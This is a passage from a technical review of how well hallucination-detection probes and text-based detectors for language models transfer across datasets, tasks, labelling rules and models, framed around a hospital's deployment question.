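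The in-domain average is 0.76 and the average for the other twelve cells is 0.69, a loss of 0.08 before rounding. For Qwen2.5 7B the averages are 0.78 and 0.71. The loss depends heavily on the pair of datasets. Probes trained on HotpotQA did slightly better on HaluEval than HaluEval's own probe. That result is less impressive because the makers of HaluEval took its questions from HotpotQA. At the other extreme, a probe trained on SQuAD scored 0.57 on TriviaQA, where TriviaQA's own probe scored 0.73. The paper says that all the values exceed 0.6, but two in its table do not. A probe trained on TriviaQA, the hospital's likely choice, lost 0.11 on average.

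The comparison between methods is less reliable than the overall pattern. The ICR Probe beat SAPLMA by 1.6 percentage points on one model, without error ranges, and scored low in the later benchmark by Li and colleagues. The labels are also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues write that they come from annotated hallucination datasets, but SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA contain only questions and reference answers, so the labels must depend on a rule that the paper does not describe.

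### New subjects and new forms of answer

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, used much more varied tasks. They gave five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters 1,000 questions from each of six domains, and counted an answer as a hallucination if it did not match the reference answer.

| Domain | What the model had to do | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|
| General | Answer trivia questions (TriviaQA) | Free text |
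| Legal | Identify the holding of a court case | Five options |
| Financial | Classify the sentiment of a sentence about finance | Three labels |
| Science | Answer school science questions | Four options |
| Moral | Judge everyday behaviour | Two labels |
| Code | Decide whether code has a security vulnerability | Two labels |

Vaddi and Vaddi's probe builds on work by Gao and colleagues, who reported that fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in a model's feed-forward layers are enough to predict hallucinations. The input for each neuron $j$ is $a_j \lVert w_j \rVert$, where $a_j$ is the neuron's activation and $\lVert w_j \rVert$ is the length of the vector through which the neuron acts on the hidden state. Each answer therefore has more than 300,000 inputs. Vaddi and Vaddi fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the weights' absolute values to the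 loss. The penalty makes most weights exactly zero, so the probe uses a small set of neurons.

The transfer matrix below gives the mean AUROC over the five models:

| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | **0.86** | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Legal | 0.53 | **0.80** | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Financial | 0.53 | 0.60 | **0.81** | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
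| Science | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.54 | **0.80** | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Moral | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.55 | **0.85** | 0.53 |
| Code | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.51 | **0.59** |

If $T_{ij}$ is the score of a probe trained on domain $i$ and tested on domain $j$, and $D$ is the number of domains, the average transfer loss is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i} T_{ii} - \frac{1}{D(D-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} T_{ij} = 0.783 - 0.563 = 0.220$$

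An AUROC of 0.5 corresponds to guessing, so the probes' average advantage over guessing fell from 0.283 to 0.063, a loss of 78%. Vaddi and Vaddi describe the loss as about 28% of the probe's power to discriminate, dividing the drop by the full 0.783. The drop in AUROC ranged from 0.16 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.29 for Phi-3.5-mini, with no clear trend by model size. Probes barely worked on code even in-domain, but without code the average still fell from 0.82 to 0.59.

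It is less clear that the probes were detecting hallucinations. A model that labels a sentence neutral when the annotators labelled it positive, or that misses a vulnerability in a piece of code, has made an error but has not invented anything. The moral questions are even less like the hospital's problem, because an "error" on them is a disagreement with the annotators' moral judgement. Vaddi and Vaddi measured how well a probe for one kind of wrong answer detects other kinds, some of which have little in common with an invented dose.

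The loss may come from the form of the answers as much as from the subject. Transfer was best between law and science, averaging 0.71 over the two directions, against 0.55 for all the other pairs. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that this is because both fields rely on structured reasoning. But these were the only two domains with multiple-choice questions, so the probes may have picked up something about how a model chooses between listed options. The moral and code tasks share a format too, but the code probes were so weak that we can learn little from this pair. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to test probes on the same subject in several formats and on several subjects in the same format.

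Some probes also ranked answers backwards, which the averages don't show. Probes trained on law and tested on moral questions had an average AUROC of 0.55, but they ranged from 0.26 for Phi-3.5-mini to 0.78 for Nemotron-Mini-4B. At 0.26, the probe rated a correct answer as more likely to be wrong than an incorrect one 74% of the time, which is unlikely to be chance with 192 test answers. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the same neurons are associated with wrong answers in one domain and right answers in another.

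Some of these reversals may have a simpler explanation. Suppose a model's mistakes on code are mostly wrong "yes" answers, and its mistakes on moral questions are mostly wrong "no" answers. A probe that had only learned to detect "yes" would then rank the moral answers backwards. This could have happened with Nemotron-Mini-4B, whose code probe scored only 0.56 on code and 0.21 on moral questions. Whatever the cause, a deployer without labels cannot tell a reversed probe from a working one.

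Individual scores in the matrix are not very reliable. The test sets contain between 26 and 264 answers, and the smallest produced one of the highest transfer scores, 0.88 for a trivia probe on Llama 3.1 8B's moral answers. The paper reports the in-domain scores again in a robustness check, where the financial score for Llama 3.1 8B is 0.66 instead of 0.89.

### A new task and a new labelling rule

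Dubanowska and colleagues kept the generator the same but trained probes on either RAGTruth or SQuAD and tested them on the other. Their linear probe for Llama 2 7B, a logistic regression on the last token's hidden state, fell from a pooled AUROC of 0.80 on RAGTruth to 0.51 on SQuAD, where SAPLMA scored 0.55 and a random forest scored 0.50. A logistic regression trained on SQuAD also transferred poorly to RAGTruth, scoring 0.51 on question answering, 0.54 on data-to-text writing and 0.49 on summarization.

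The drop from 0.80 to 0.51 overstates the loss, because much of a probe's pooled RAGTruth score can come from differences between tasks. It is fairer to compare scores down the column. A logistic regression trained on SQuAD itself scored 0.69 there, so the loss was 0.18, which is still nearly all of the probe's advantage over guessing. Training only on RAGTruth's question-answering task, which also pairs questions with short passages, did not help, and the score on SQuAD was again 0.51.

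The labelling rule also differed between SQuAD and RAGTruth. For SQuAD, Dubanowska and colleagues had Llama 2 7B answer the questions, then had Llama 3 70B judge each answer against the reference. They do not report how often people agreed with this judge. RAGTruth's annotators applied a faithfulness rule, so an answer that gives the right name but adds an invented date could pass in SQuAD and count as a hallucination in RAGTruth. Concept shift, which no probe could avoid, may therefore account for part of the loss.

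Another part may be an artefact of how the team calculated AUROC. The logistic regression's reported AUROC usually equals its reported recall. This happens when AUROC is calculated from yes-or-no predictions instead of continuous scores, and recall is averaged over hallucinated and correct answers. AUROC is then $(1 + R - F)/2$, as for the naïve classifier. If every score in the new dataset falls below the threshold, the recall on hallucinated answers, $R$, and the false-positive rate, $F$, are both 0. The formula then gives 0.5, even if every hallucinated answer scored higher than every correct one. So the logistic regression may have ranked the SQuAD answers better than its reported AUROC of 0.51 would imply, but with the threshold in the wrong place.

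SAPLMA's result does not have this problem. SAPLMA flagged every SQuAD answer, so the formula would give exactly 0.5, but the reported AUROC was 0.55. The AUROC must therefore come from its continuous scores, so SAPLMA did rank the answers almost at random. Its threshold was also useless, since only about a quarter of the answers were labeled as hallucinations.

Dubanowska and colleagues also trained the logistic regression on each RAGTruth task separately and tested it on all three:

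| Trained on | Question answering | Data-to-text writing | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | **0.57** | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Data-to-text writing | 0.56 | **0.56** | 0.45 |
| Summarization | 0.53 | 0.51 | **0.60** |

The average is 0.58 on the diagonal and 0.52 elsewhere, a loss of only 0.06. That is as small as the losses between sets of short questions, but here the scores were already low on the diagonal. In the main results, logistic regression reached 0.64 to 0.69 within tasks. The diagonal is lower because Dubanowska and colleagues ran the transfer test on the layer with the best pooled score, which may only be good at recognizing the task. Another layer might have transferred better, so the table is weak evidence for or against transfer.

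Some probes stayed above chance. With Llama 3 8B, a random forest trained on data-to-text writing scored 0.63 on question answering, and one trained on summarization scored 0.61, compared with 0.74 for a forest trained on question answering. Dubanowska and colleagues acknowledge that some methods might work well on particular pairs of datasets, or for a narrower definition of hallucination.

### Long answers, short answers and mathematics

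The hospital's answers would be paragraphs that mix true and false statements. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes for this kind of text in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. The probes score each token as the model generates it, to detect invented entities such as names, dates and citations.

To get labels, Obeso and colleagues asked models thousands of questions that call for detailed answers about people, court cases, scientific topics and publications. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then marked the entities in each answer and labelled them as supported or not. A person checked the labels of 50 entities and agreed with 84% of them. In a second check, they inserted 904 errors into rewritten Wikipedia passages. The labelling procedure caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

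The probe is a logistic regression on each token's hidden state near the model's last layer. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. Training gives increasing weight to that highest score because an error is often confined to one token, as in "born in 2002", where only the last digits may be wrong. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, this linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, and adding a small set of trained weights inside the model raised it to 0.90. A version of semantic entropy adapted to long text scored 0.71.

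The probes transferred better in one direction than the other. Those trained on long answers also worked well on short ones, but those trained on short answers could not match them on long text. This is bad news for the hospital's plan, since trivia answers are short and answers about protocols are long. Long answers contain many entities in many contexts, including some short factual statements much like trivia answers, which may be why they make better training data. (The probes behind the headline results for Obeso and colleagues' two main models had both long answers and TriviaQA answers in their training data, so their good TriviaQA scores are not evidence of transfer.)

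The probes also separated right from wrong answers to mathematical problems, although their training labels covered only entities, so they must respond to more than invented names. Obeso and colleagues also noticed that, in ordinary text, the probes sometimes highlighted false claims that contained no clear entity.

Such a probe would still not flag a textbook dose that is correct but missing from the hospital's protocols, because Obeso and colleagues labelled entities by checking them against real-world facts.

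### Another model's text and another model's activations

"Using a probe on another model" can mean two very different procedures. Here, $f_A(x)$ denotes model A's activations on a text $x$, and $w_A$ denotes the weights of a probe trained on those activations.

In the first procedure, model B writes an answer $x_B$, and the deployer feeds it to model A, whose activations the probe was trained on. The score depends on $w_A \cdot f_A(x_B)$, where $w_A$ is the probe's weight vector and $f_A(x_B)$ is A's activations on the answer. Obeso and colleagues report that this works reliably. They also found that labelled answers from one model can train an effective probe on another. Someone who changes models can therefore feed the old labelled answers to the new model, record its activations and fit a new probe without new labels.

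In the second procedure, the deployer applies A's probe directly to B's activations, so the score depends on $w_A \cdot f_B(x_B)$. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five pairs of models, after mapping the hidden states to a common size. The AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The reason is that the individual numbers in a hidden state have no fixed meaning. Each model arrives at its own arrangement during training. Imagine that model B holds exactly the same information as model A but with the axes rotated, so that $h_B = Qh_A$ for some rotation $Q$. Applying A's probe to B then gives

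$$w_A \cdot h_B = w_A \cdot Qh_A = (Q^{\top} w_A) \cdot h_A$$

This is the score of a different probe on model A, with direction $Q^{\top} w_A$. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, with a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$. The new probe would be almost unrelated to hallucination, even though all the information that $w_A$ used is still there. Real models differ by more than a rotation, which makes transfer even harder.

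Deng and colleagues combined the hidden states of an answer's tokens using weights based on the distances between them, which a rotation does not change. This raised the AUROC for transfer between models to between 0.62 and 0.67, about the same as perplexity (0.63) and below semantic entropy (0.75), which are both training-free scores. The full CHORD method learns a richer set of relations from several models at once, and Deng and colleagues report that it outperforms the alternatives they tested. But a deployer who wants to move an ordinary probe to a new model's activations would do better with a training-free score.

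Feeding the text to the original model is more practical, and it works even when the generator is available only through an API. But model A's activations can reflect only what A has learned about a drug or a court case, not how uncertain B was when it wrote the answer. Simhi and colleagues compared two models on questions that both could answer and found that their mistakes overlapped little. Of the questions that at least one model got wrong, both got only 9% to 16% wrong. They also report that a probe is worse at detecting a model's hallucinations if its training examples were not built around that model's own mistakes. These results are consistent with the claim by Obeso and colleagues that probes remain effective on other models' text, since that claim allows for some loss.

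### Matching the loss to what changed

The studies used different probes, models and labels, so the figures below are not a controlled comparison, but they show roughly how the loss grows as more things change.

| Study | What changed | In-domain | After the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simhi and colleagues | Prompt | Not comparable | Within 5% of in-domain |
| Zhang and colleagues | Source of short questions | 0.76 to 0.78 | 0.69 to 0.71 |
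| Vaddi and Vaddi | Subject, task and often form of answer | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Dubanowska and colleagues | Dataset and labelling rule | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Deng and colleagues | Model whose activations the probe reads | Not comparable | 0.47 to 0.52 |

Two of the teams tested SAPLMA, so its results come closest to a direct comparison. It lost about 10% when Zhang and colleagues moved it between sets of short questions, and almost all of its advantage over guessing when Dubanowska and colleagues moved it from RAGTruth to SQuAD. The generators also differed, so the datasets may not fully explain the gap between these two results. But that gap is far larger than the one between SAPLMA and the ICR Probe on the same data. For someone choosing a probe to deploy, how closely the training data resembles the target domain probably matters more than the probe's design.

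A change of subject alone may reduce performance less than these averages suggest. Probes had moderate losses when moved between sets of trivia, Wikipedia and multi-step questions, which cover different facts. The large losses came when the task or the labelling rule changed as well. No study changed subject, task and labelling rule one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

Moving from trivia to the hospital's protocols would change the subject, the length of the answers and the labelling rule. The hospital can keep the model the same by generating the trivia answers with the model it intends to deploy. Even so, the move looks more like the one from RAGTruth to SQuAD than the one from HotpotQA to HaluEval. Until the hospital has labels of its own, it should assume that a trivia-trained probe might be close to useless on the protocols.

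### Whether a universal hallucination signal exists

Some of these researchers draw conclusions about how language models work that go beyond what their transfer results show. Vaddi and Vaddi argue that hallucination has no universal signature and involves different neurons in different domains. Simhi and colleagues take the transfer between prompts as evidence of a consistent underlying mechanism, and Obeso and colleagues suggest that their probes capture fundamental patterns of hallucination.

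A probe that fails to transfer has not learned a general signal, but such a signal may still exist. Training can use any feature that separates the two labels, including accidental ones, and there will be many of these when a probe has 300,000 neurons as inputs and at most 1,000 training examples. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained a probe on the same domain with a different random seed, on average only 47% of the neurons selected in at least one run were selected in both. Since the selection changes that much within a domain, finding different neurons in another domain is weak evidence of a different mechanism.

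They also tested whether the selected neurons cause hallucinations. Setting the neurons to zero changed the hallucination rate by about 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They conclude that the neurons' activity is associated with hallucination but can't be used to control it, and they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

Successful transfer can also have more than one explanation. A probe for invented entities could work on several models' text because the invented names and citations are unusual input for any model that reads them. Obeso and colleagues cite earlier work that found directions in a model's activations that indicate whether it recognizes an entity. A probe that relies on this signal could be useful in many domains, but it would be detecting unfamiliar entities rather than hallucination. It would miss a wrong dose for a familiar drug,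 and it might flag a correct answer about a rare disease.

A better test would be to train a probe on many datasets with different subjects, formats and labelling rules, so that no accidental feature worked on all of them. The probe would then be tested on a dataset that differed from these in all three respects. A high score would be good evidence of a shared signal, but a low score could mean either that the signal was missing or that the probe had failed to find it.

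## How text-based detectors do on tasks they were not trained for

The hospital can download a text-based detector that somebody else has already trained and run it on answers from any generator, including one behind an API. The scores of these detectors vary widely on tasks they were not trained for. They compare an answer with a document, which should work in much the same way whether the document describes a restaurant or a drug, but they also learn patterns specific to their training data.

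### How the detectors work

*LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) trains a token classifier built on ModernBERT, a language model that reads text but does not generate it. The input joins the documents, the question and the answer, up to 4,096 tokens, and only the answer's tokens count towards the training loss. The detector gives each answer token a probability of being hallucinated, then merges neighbouring tokens above 0.5 into a span.

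The larger version has 396 million parameters and checks 30 to 60 answers per second on one graphics card. On RAGTruth, which also supplied its training data, it has an F1 of 79% for whole answers, pooled across tasks. That matches the roughly 30 times larger Llama 2 13B model that Niu and colleagues fine-tuned on the same data. Like that model's, its F1 varies widely by task, from 89% on data-to-text writing to 60% on summaries.

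Labelled examples of real errors are scarce, so Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, had GPT-4 help write training data for their sentence-level detector. One of their procedures starts from a claim and works backwards to a document:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into separate facts, such as "the ward has 40 beds."
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination, such as "the ward has two wings" and "each wing has 20 beds."
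3. GPT-4 writes a document that contains all of these sentences. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes the document again without one of the sentences. The new version is almost the same but no longer supports the claim.

The other procedure starts from a real document. GPT-4 summarizes a passage in one sentence, and the program then deletes sentences from the passage one at a time to see when it no longer supports the summary. The two procedures produced about 14,000 examples, and Tang and colleagues added 21,000 from an existing dataset of sentence pairs. Their best model, which has 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4's accuracy on ten human-labelled datasets at about 1/400 of the cost.

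MiniCheck's final verdict on a sentence $c$ is "supported" if it finds that at least one document supports the sentence. Formally, the verdict is $\max_j M(D_j, c)$, where $M(D_j, c)$ is 1 if MiniCheck judges $c$ supported by document $D_j$ and 0 if not. Checking sentences and documents one at a time can, in principle, produce false alarms when the support for a sentence is spread over two documents, or when the sentence begins with "it" and makes sense only after the previous sentence.

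Among the detectors that generate text, the Llama model from Niu and colleagues outputs only the hallucinated passages, while FAVA copies the whole answer and marks the unsupported parts. FAVA's training data consisted of Wikipedia-based passages with inserted errors.

Some prompted models can generate reasoning before they list the unsupported passages. Prompting also lets the hospital write its own labelling rule into the prompt, whereas a fine-tuned detector follows the rule used to label its training data.

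### Seven detectors on six tasks

Huang and Lane compared all of these approaches on SHAM-Bench, a set of 6,461 answers in which human annotators marked the hallucinated spans. The answers come from six existing datasets and cover six tasks: answering questions with supplied documents, answering questions without them, data-to-text writing, biography, summarization and translation.

The tests also covered AlignScore and PsiloQA. AlignScore rates how well each sentence agrees with the evidence. PsiloQA is a token classifier like LettuceDetect, but it was trained on answers that models gave to Wikipedia questions without seeing any documents, and GPT-4o labelled those answers.

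The table shows span scores for the five detectors that mark spans. Huang and Lane calculated F1 for each answer by comparing the tokens the detector marked with those the annotators marked, then averaged over answers. The overall score is the average of the six task scores, and the standard deviation measures how much those scores vary.

| Test set | Llama 2 13B trained on RAGTruth | LettuceDetect | PsiloQA | FAVA | GPT-5-mini with reasoning |
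|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, questions with documents | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| RAGTruth, data-to-text | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| RAGTruth, summaries | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| FaithBench, summaries | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Zhou, older summaries | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| Zhou, translations | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
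| Mu-SHROOM, questions without documents | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| FAVABench, questions without documents | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| HalluEntity, biographies | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| **Overall** | **0.518** | **0.482** | **0.239** | **0.381** | **0.498** |
| Standard deviation | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

The RAGTruth-trained Llama model has the highest overall score because it does well on the tasks it was trained on. It scored 0.84 on RAGTruth summaries but only 0.32 on FaithBench summaries. GPT-5-mini came second overall, and its scores varied much less between tasks. Huang and Lane conclude that fine-tuned detectors do well in the domain they were trained on and worse elsewhere, while prompted models that reason are more robust.

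### How much of the gap is transfer loss

Much of the drop from 0.84 to 0.32 probably comes from the way the benchmark averages F1 rather than from transfer loss. An answer without hallucinations has nothing to find, so its F1 needs a special rule. Huang and Lane do not state their rule, but they report that one model averaged 0.67 on such answers, which is possible only if a detector gets credit, presumably a full 1, for flagging nothing.

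A detector that never flagged anything would then score well wherever most answers contain no hallucinations. Kovács and Recski's published precision and recall imply that 204 of the 900 RAGTruth test summaries contain a hallucination, so this detector would score 0.77 on them, higher than LettuceDetect, FAVA or GPT-5-mini. It would score about 0.82 on RAGTruth's answers to questions and 0.36 on its data-to-text answers. On the older Zhou summaries, 91% of which contain a hallucination, it would score 0.09.

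One of the prompted models in the benchmark, Olmo 3 7B with an automatically tuned prompt, seems to have flagged almost nothing. It scored 0.79 on RAGTruth's questions, 0.75 on its summaries and 0.36 on data-to-text writing, all close to what a detector that never flags anything would score.

Kovács and Recski report that the fine-tuned Llama model has a span F1 of only 39% on RAGTruth summaries when F1 is calculated from overlapping characters instead. The model was already poor at locating errors in summaries from its own training distribution, so moving to FaithBench cannot have lowered its score by anything like 0.52.

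Comparing scores within a row of the table is more reliable, because every detector is scored on the same answers. On the six test sets from outside RAGTruth, GPT-5-mini averages 0.46, the Llama model 0.37, LettuceDetect 0.36, PsiloQA 0.35 and FAVA 0.32. GPT-5-mini beat every fine-tuned detector on four of the six. This supports Huang and Lane's conclusion, but the lead is about 0.1, far smaller than one would expect from the contrast between 0.84 and 0.32.

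PsiloQA scores below 0.1 on RAGTruth because it flags too much, rather than too little. This is consistent with Huang and Lane's finding that detectors tend to reproduce the hallucination rate of their training data.

MiniCheck and AlignScore flag whole sentences, so Huang and Lane also scored every detector by sentence. GPT-5-mini scored highest, at 0.69, and MiniCheck scored 0.63, about the same as the two detectors trained on RAGTruth. MiniCheck was weakest on RAGTruth's question-answering (0.47) and data-to-text (0.49) tasks. AlignScore fell to 0.29 on the data-to-text task. Huang and Lane think it treated correct sentences based on JSON records as unsupported because it had probably never been trained on such records. A hospital whose protocols are mostly tables should test for this problem.

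### What reasoning and prompt tuning add

Letting GPT-5-mini reason raised its overall span score from 0.425 to 0.498. Qwen3 4B, a much smaller model, gained more, rising from 0.298 to 0.442. Most of Qwen's improvement seems to come from fewer false alarms, since its average score on answers without hallucinations rose from 0.13 to 0.67.

Reasoning lowered some of the scores in Huang and Lane's tables, although they write that it helped every model on every task. Qwen did slightly worse with reasoning on biographies and translations, and the reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B scored 0.54 on RAGTruth's questions, against 0.67 for the ordinary version. The silent-detector effect could explain the Olmo result, since a model that flags less scores higher on clean answers.

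Automatically tuning the prompt with 45 labelled examples did not change GPT-5-mini's overall score. The score rose on summaries and on questions with documents, but fell on questions without documents and on biographies. Huang and Lane suspect that the tuning fitted the prompt too closely to the few examples. So the hospital loses little by writing its prompt without labels, at least compared with tuning it on a few dozen labelled examples from a mixture of tasks.

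The prompted detector marked at least part of 75% of the 10,066 spans the annotators had marked. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 classify the missed spans, and it attributed 64% of them to labelling mistakes. Nobody checked that classification by hand, so it is weak evidence that the detector is better than its score. The remaining misses were mostly subtle errors, such as a summary that turns a single example into a general rule.

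### Limits of SHAM-Bench

RAGTruth supplies about 41% of the answers, including all the questions with documents and all the data-to-text writing. The overall score gives each of the six tasks equal weight, and a detector trained on RAGTruth has an advantage in two of them and part of a third.

Another 38% of the answers come from the Zhou dataset. Systems older than today's large language models wrote these answers, and they made different mistakes from those a current model makes. LettuceDetect's relatively good score of 0.56 on the Zhou summaries is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on the hospital's answers.

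The six groups of annotators also followed different rules. Some marked only the wrong words and others marked whole phrases, so a detector can find the right error and still lose points for marking more or fewer words than the annotators did. Huang and Lane did not check the labels themselves. They believe these differences would not change the ranking of detectors, but they did not test this.

GPT-5-mini's largest leads over the fine-tuned detectors were on biographies and Mu-SHROOM, where GPT-5 had retrieved the evidence. This may also have given GPT-5-mini an advantage, since a model from the same family might use that evidence more easily.

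### Training on a substitute dataset

SHAM-Bench compares detectors that differ in both design and training data. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the design fixed and changes the data, so it more directly estimates how much performance a detector loses when trained on a substitute dataset.

Their answers come from systems that call tools. A hospital assistant might look up a dose in a drug database, for instance, and then write a reply from the result. Even if the lookup worked, the reply can still be wrong. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish four errors:

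- The answer contradicts the tool's output.
- The answer adds something that the output does not support.
- The answer mentions or offers an action that no available tool can carry out, such as booking an appointment.
- The answer leaves out information that the user needed.

ToolHACE has 37,135 training examples and 11,606 test examples. A language model or a program created most of the errors by changing a correct answer or the tool output behind it, for example by replacing a value so that the two no longer matched. Small language models produced others in ordinary use, and larger models labelled them. Ten people reviewed 500 examples and agreed with 90% to 97% of the labels, depending on the category.

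Ivanov and colleagues trained detectors on ToolHACE itself and on four substitutes. Two of these are RAGTruth and PsiloQA's training data, both introduced earlier. The third is HAD, a dataset with a detailed classification of errors in many writing tasks. They made the fourth by inserting errors into tool-calling conversations from a collection called Glaive, much as they had for ToolHACE. The scores below are F1, in percent, averaged over the first three error types. Omissions are excluded because they have no span to mark.

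| Training data | Qwen3.5 2B | Loss | ModernBERT-large | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolHACE (in-domain) | 79.0 | | 64.7 | |
| Glaive with inserted errors | 47.3 | 31.7 | 29.4 | 35.4 |
| RAGTruth | 44.3 | 34.7 | 44.2 | 20.5 |
| PsiloQA | 44.0 | 34.9 | 4.9 | 59.8 |
| HAD | 34.3 | 44.7 | 13.4 | 51.4 |

(The ModernBERT detector trained on RAGTruth is LettuceDetect as Kovács and Recski released it.)

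Every substitute dataset lowered performance by at least 20 points. Glaive was the best substitute for Qwen and RAGTruth the best for ModernBERT, so the best choice depended partly on the model. Although Glaive matches the target task and uses the same kinds of inserted error, it was only 3 points better than RAGTruth for Qwen and was 15 points worse for ModernBERT.

The losses are smaller, but still large, when the detector only has to judge an answer as a whole. Qwen then averaged 95.4 when trained on ToolHACE's own data, 72.0 with RAGTruth, 65.5 with HAD and about 56 with either Glaive or PsiloQA. These averages also include correct answers. RAGTruth was clearly the best substitute on this measure.

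Part of the loss on spans comes from a difference in labelling rules. A predicted span counts as correct only if its overlap with the labelled span is at least 75% of the text the two cover together. For example, if the label marks "500 mg" and the detector marks "a dose of 500 mg", they share 6 of 16 characters, or 38%, so the detector gets no credit.

This seems to have mattered most for contradictions, where ToolHACE marks only the wrong value. Qwen trained on RAGTruth scored 22 on contradictory spans but 71 on answers that contained a contradiction. It apparently detected many of these answers but marked the wrong text in them. The hospital could accept that if a person rereads every flagged answer, but not if software deletes the marked words.

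Prompted models did well without any training data. Kimi 2.6 had a span score of 67.8, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini scored about 66, well ahead of every detector trained on a substitute. But the prompted models had an advantage. GPT-4o's prompt, for example, included ToolHACE's rule about marking only the wrong value, which a detector trained on RAGTruth could not have learned. On whole answers, where that rule matters less, the prompted models scored 64 to 66 and Qwen trained on RAGTruth scored 72.

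Adding a few labelled examples to the prompt made little difference. (Ivanov and colleagues write that it sharply reduced the span scores, but their table shows changes of no more than two points.)

The in-domain scores are probably too optimistic a standard for real deployments. The training and test errors came from the same procedures, so a detector can learn traces of the editing. For example, Ivanov and colleagues found that 99% of the answers offering an impossible action ended with "Would you like...". They removed this trace, along with clues from answer length, but others may remain. If so, the losses in the table overstate what the hospital would lose by not having its own labels.

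### A second model that reads the answer

In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) combine a text-based detector with a probe. A language model they call the observer reads the documents, the question and the finished answer without writing anything, and the probe takes the observer's hidden states as input. The detector needs only text from the generator, so it works with any generator. Obeso and colleagues had also found this when they ran probes on other models' text.

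The calculation is simple. Let $h$ be the average of the observer's hidden states over the answer's tokens, taken from a layer near the middle. Then

$$x = W^{\top}\left(\frac{h - \mu}{\sigma}\right), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Subtracting the mean $\mu$ and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ puts the numbers in $h$ on a common scale. The matrix $W$ projects the result onto the 512 directions in which the training answers vary most, and a logistic regression with weights $w$ and constant $b$ turns the projected values into a probability of hallucination, $p$.

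The reduction to 512 numbers keeps the probe from memorizing its training answers. Without the reduction, and with Qwen2.5 14B as the observer, the probe's AUROC was almost 1 on the training answers but 0.80 on the test answers. The reduction raised the test AUROC to 0.89. A stronger penalty on large weights worked equally well.

Rathmayr and colleagues trained the probe on RAGTruth and tried four observer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The probe's AUROC on all 2,700 test answers was between 0.88 and 0.89. LettuceDetect's AUROC was 0.86, and averaging the two detectors' scores gave 0.92.

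These figures pool RAGTruth's three tasks, and the naïve classifier would score about 0.72 on the same test set. But the best probe does more than recognize the task, since it averaged 0.86 within individual tasks.

MiniCheck, which was not trained on RAGTruth, scored 0.66 on the pooled answers and only 0.49 to 0.61 within individual tasks. These scores are poor for a detector that matched GPT-4 on ten other datasets. However, Rathmayr and colleagues appear to have given it whole answers, although its developers designed it for single sentences, so the test may understate its performance.

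Rathmayr and colleagues also asked each observer directly whether the answer contained anything unsupported. The AUROCs ranged from 0.42 to 0.73, far below those of the probes on the same models. These results are compatible with the good results for prompted models on SHAM-Bench, because Rathmayr and colleagues used small models, a single untuned prompt and no reasoning. They describe their scores as a lower bound.

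#### Answers from a generator missing from the training data

RAGTruth's six generators appear in both its training and test sets, so good scores on all six do not show that the probe works on a new one. Rathmayr and colleagues therefore retrained the probe, leaving out each generator in turn and keeping the number of training answers constant. Averaged over the generators, the AUROC changed by less than 0.005.

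That test had a flaw, because the probe had still trained on the test prompts, with answers from the other five generators. When Rathmayr and colleagues removed those prompts as well, the average change was −0.003, and individual generators ranged from −0.018 to +0.013. They conclude that a new generator lowers performance by at most about 0.02, but they do not claim that it has no effect. All six generators date from 2023, and a newer model may make different kinds of mistakes.

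#### A new task or labelling rule

RAGTruth's annotators labeled its training and test sets by the same rule. As Rathmayr and colleagues point out, a high score could therefore mean either that the probe detects unsupported content in general or that it has learned what these annotators tended to mark.

They tested the RAGTruth probe on HaluEval without further training. Its AUROC was 0.84 to 0.94 on questions, 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. The high AUROC on questions is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because HaluEval's errors were deliberately generated and Chen and colleagues' detector caught them easily. The result on summaries is more informative. Although RAGTruth also contains summaries, the probe's AUROC was 0.10 to 0.17 lower on HaluEval's.

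Another experiment comes close to the hospital's original plan. Rathmayr and colleagues trained four probes on question-answering data without supporting documents, labeling answers by their word overlap with a reference answer. Three of the probes had more than 400,000 training examples, against 15,090 in RAGTruth. On RAGTruth's test set, the four probes scored between 0.64 and 0.72, no better than the naïve classifier. They also differed from the RAGTruth probes in layer and numerical precision, and they lacked the 512-number reduction. They scored 0.08 to 0.21 lower than RAGTruth probes that also lacked the reduction. Training on many trivia answers did not make up for the differences in task and in what counted as an error.

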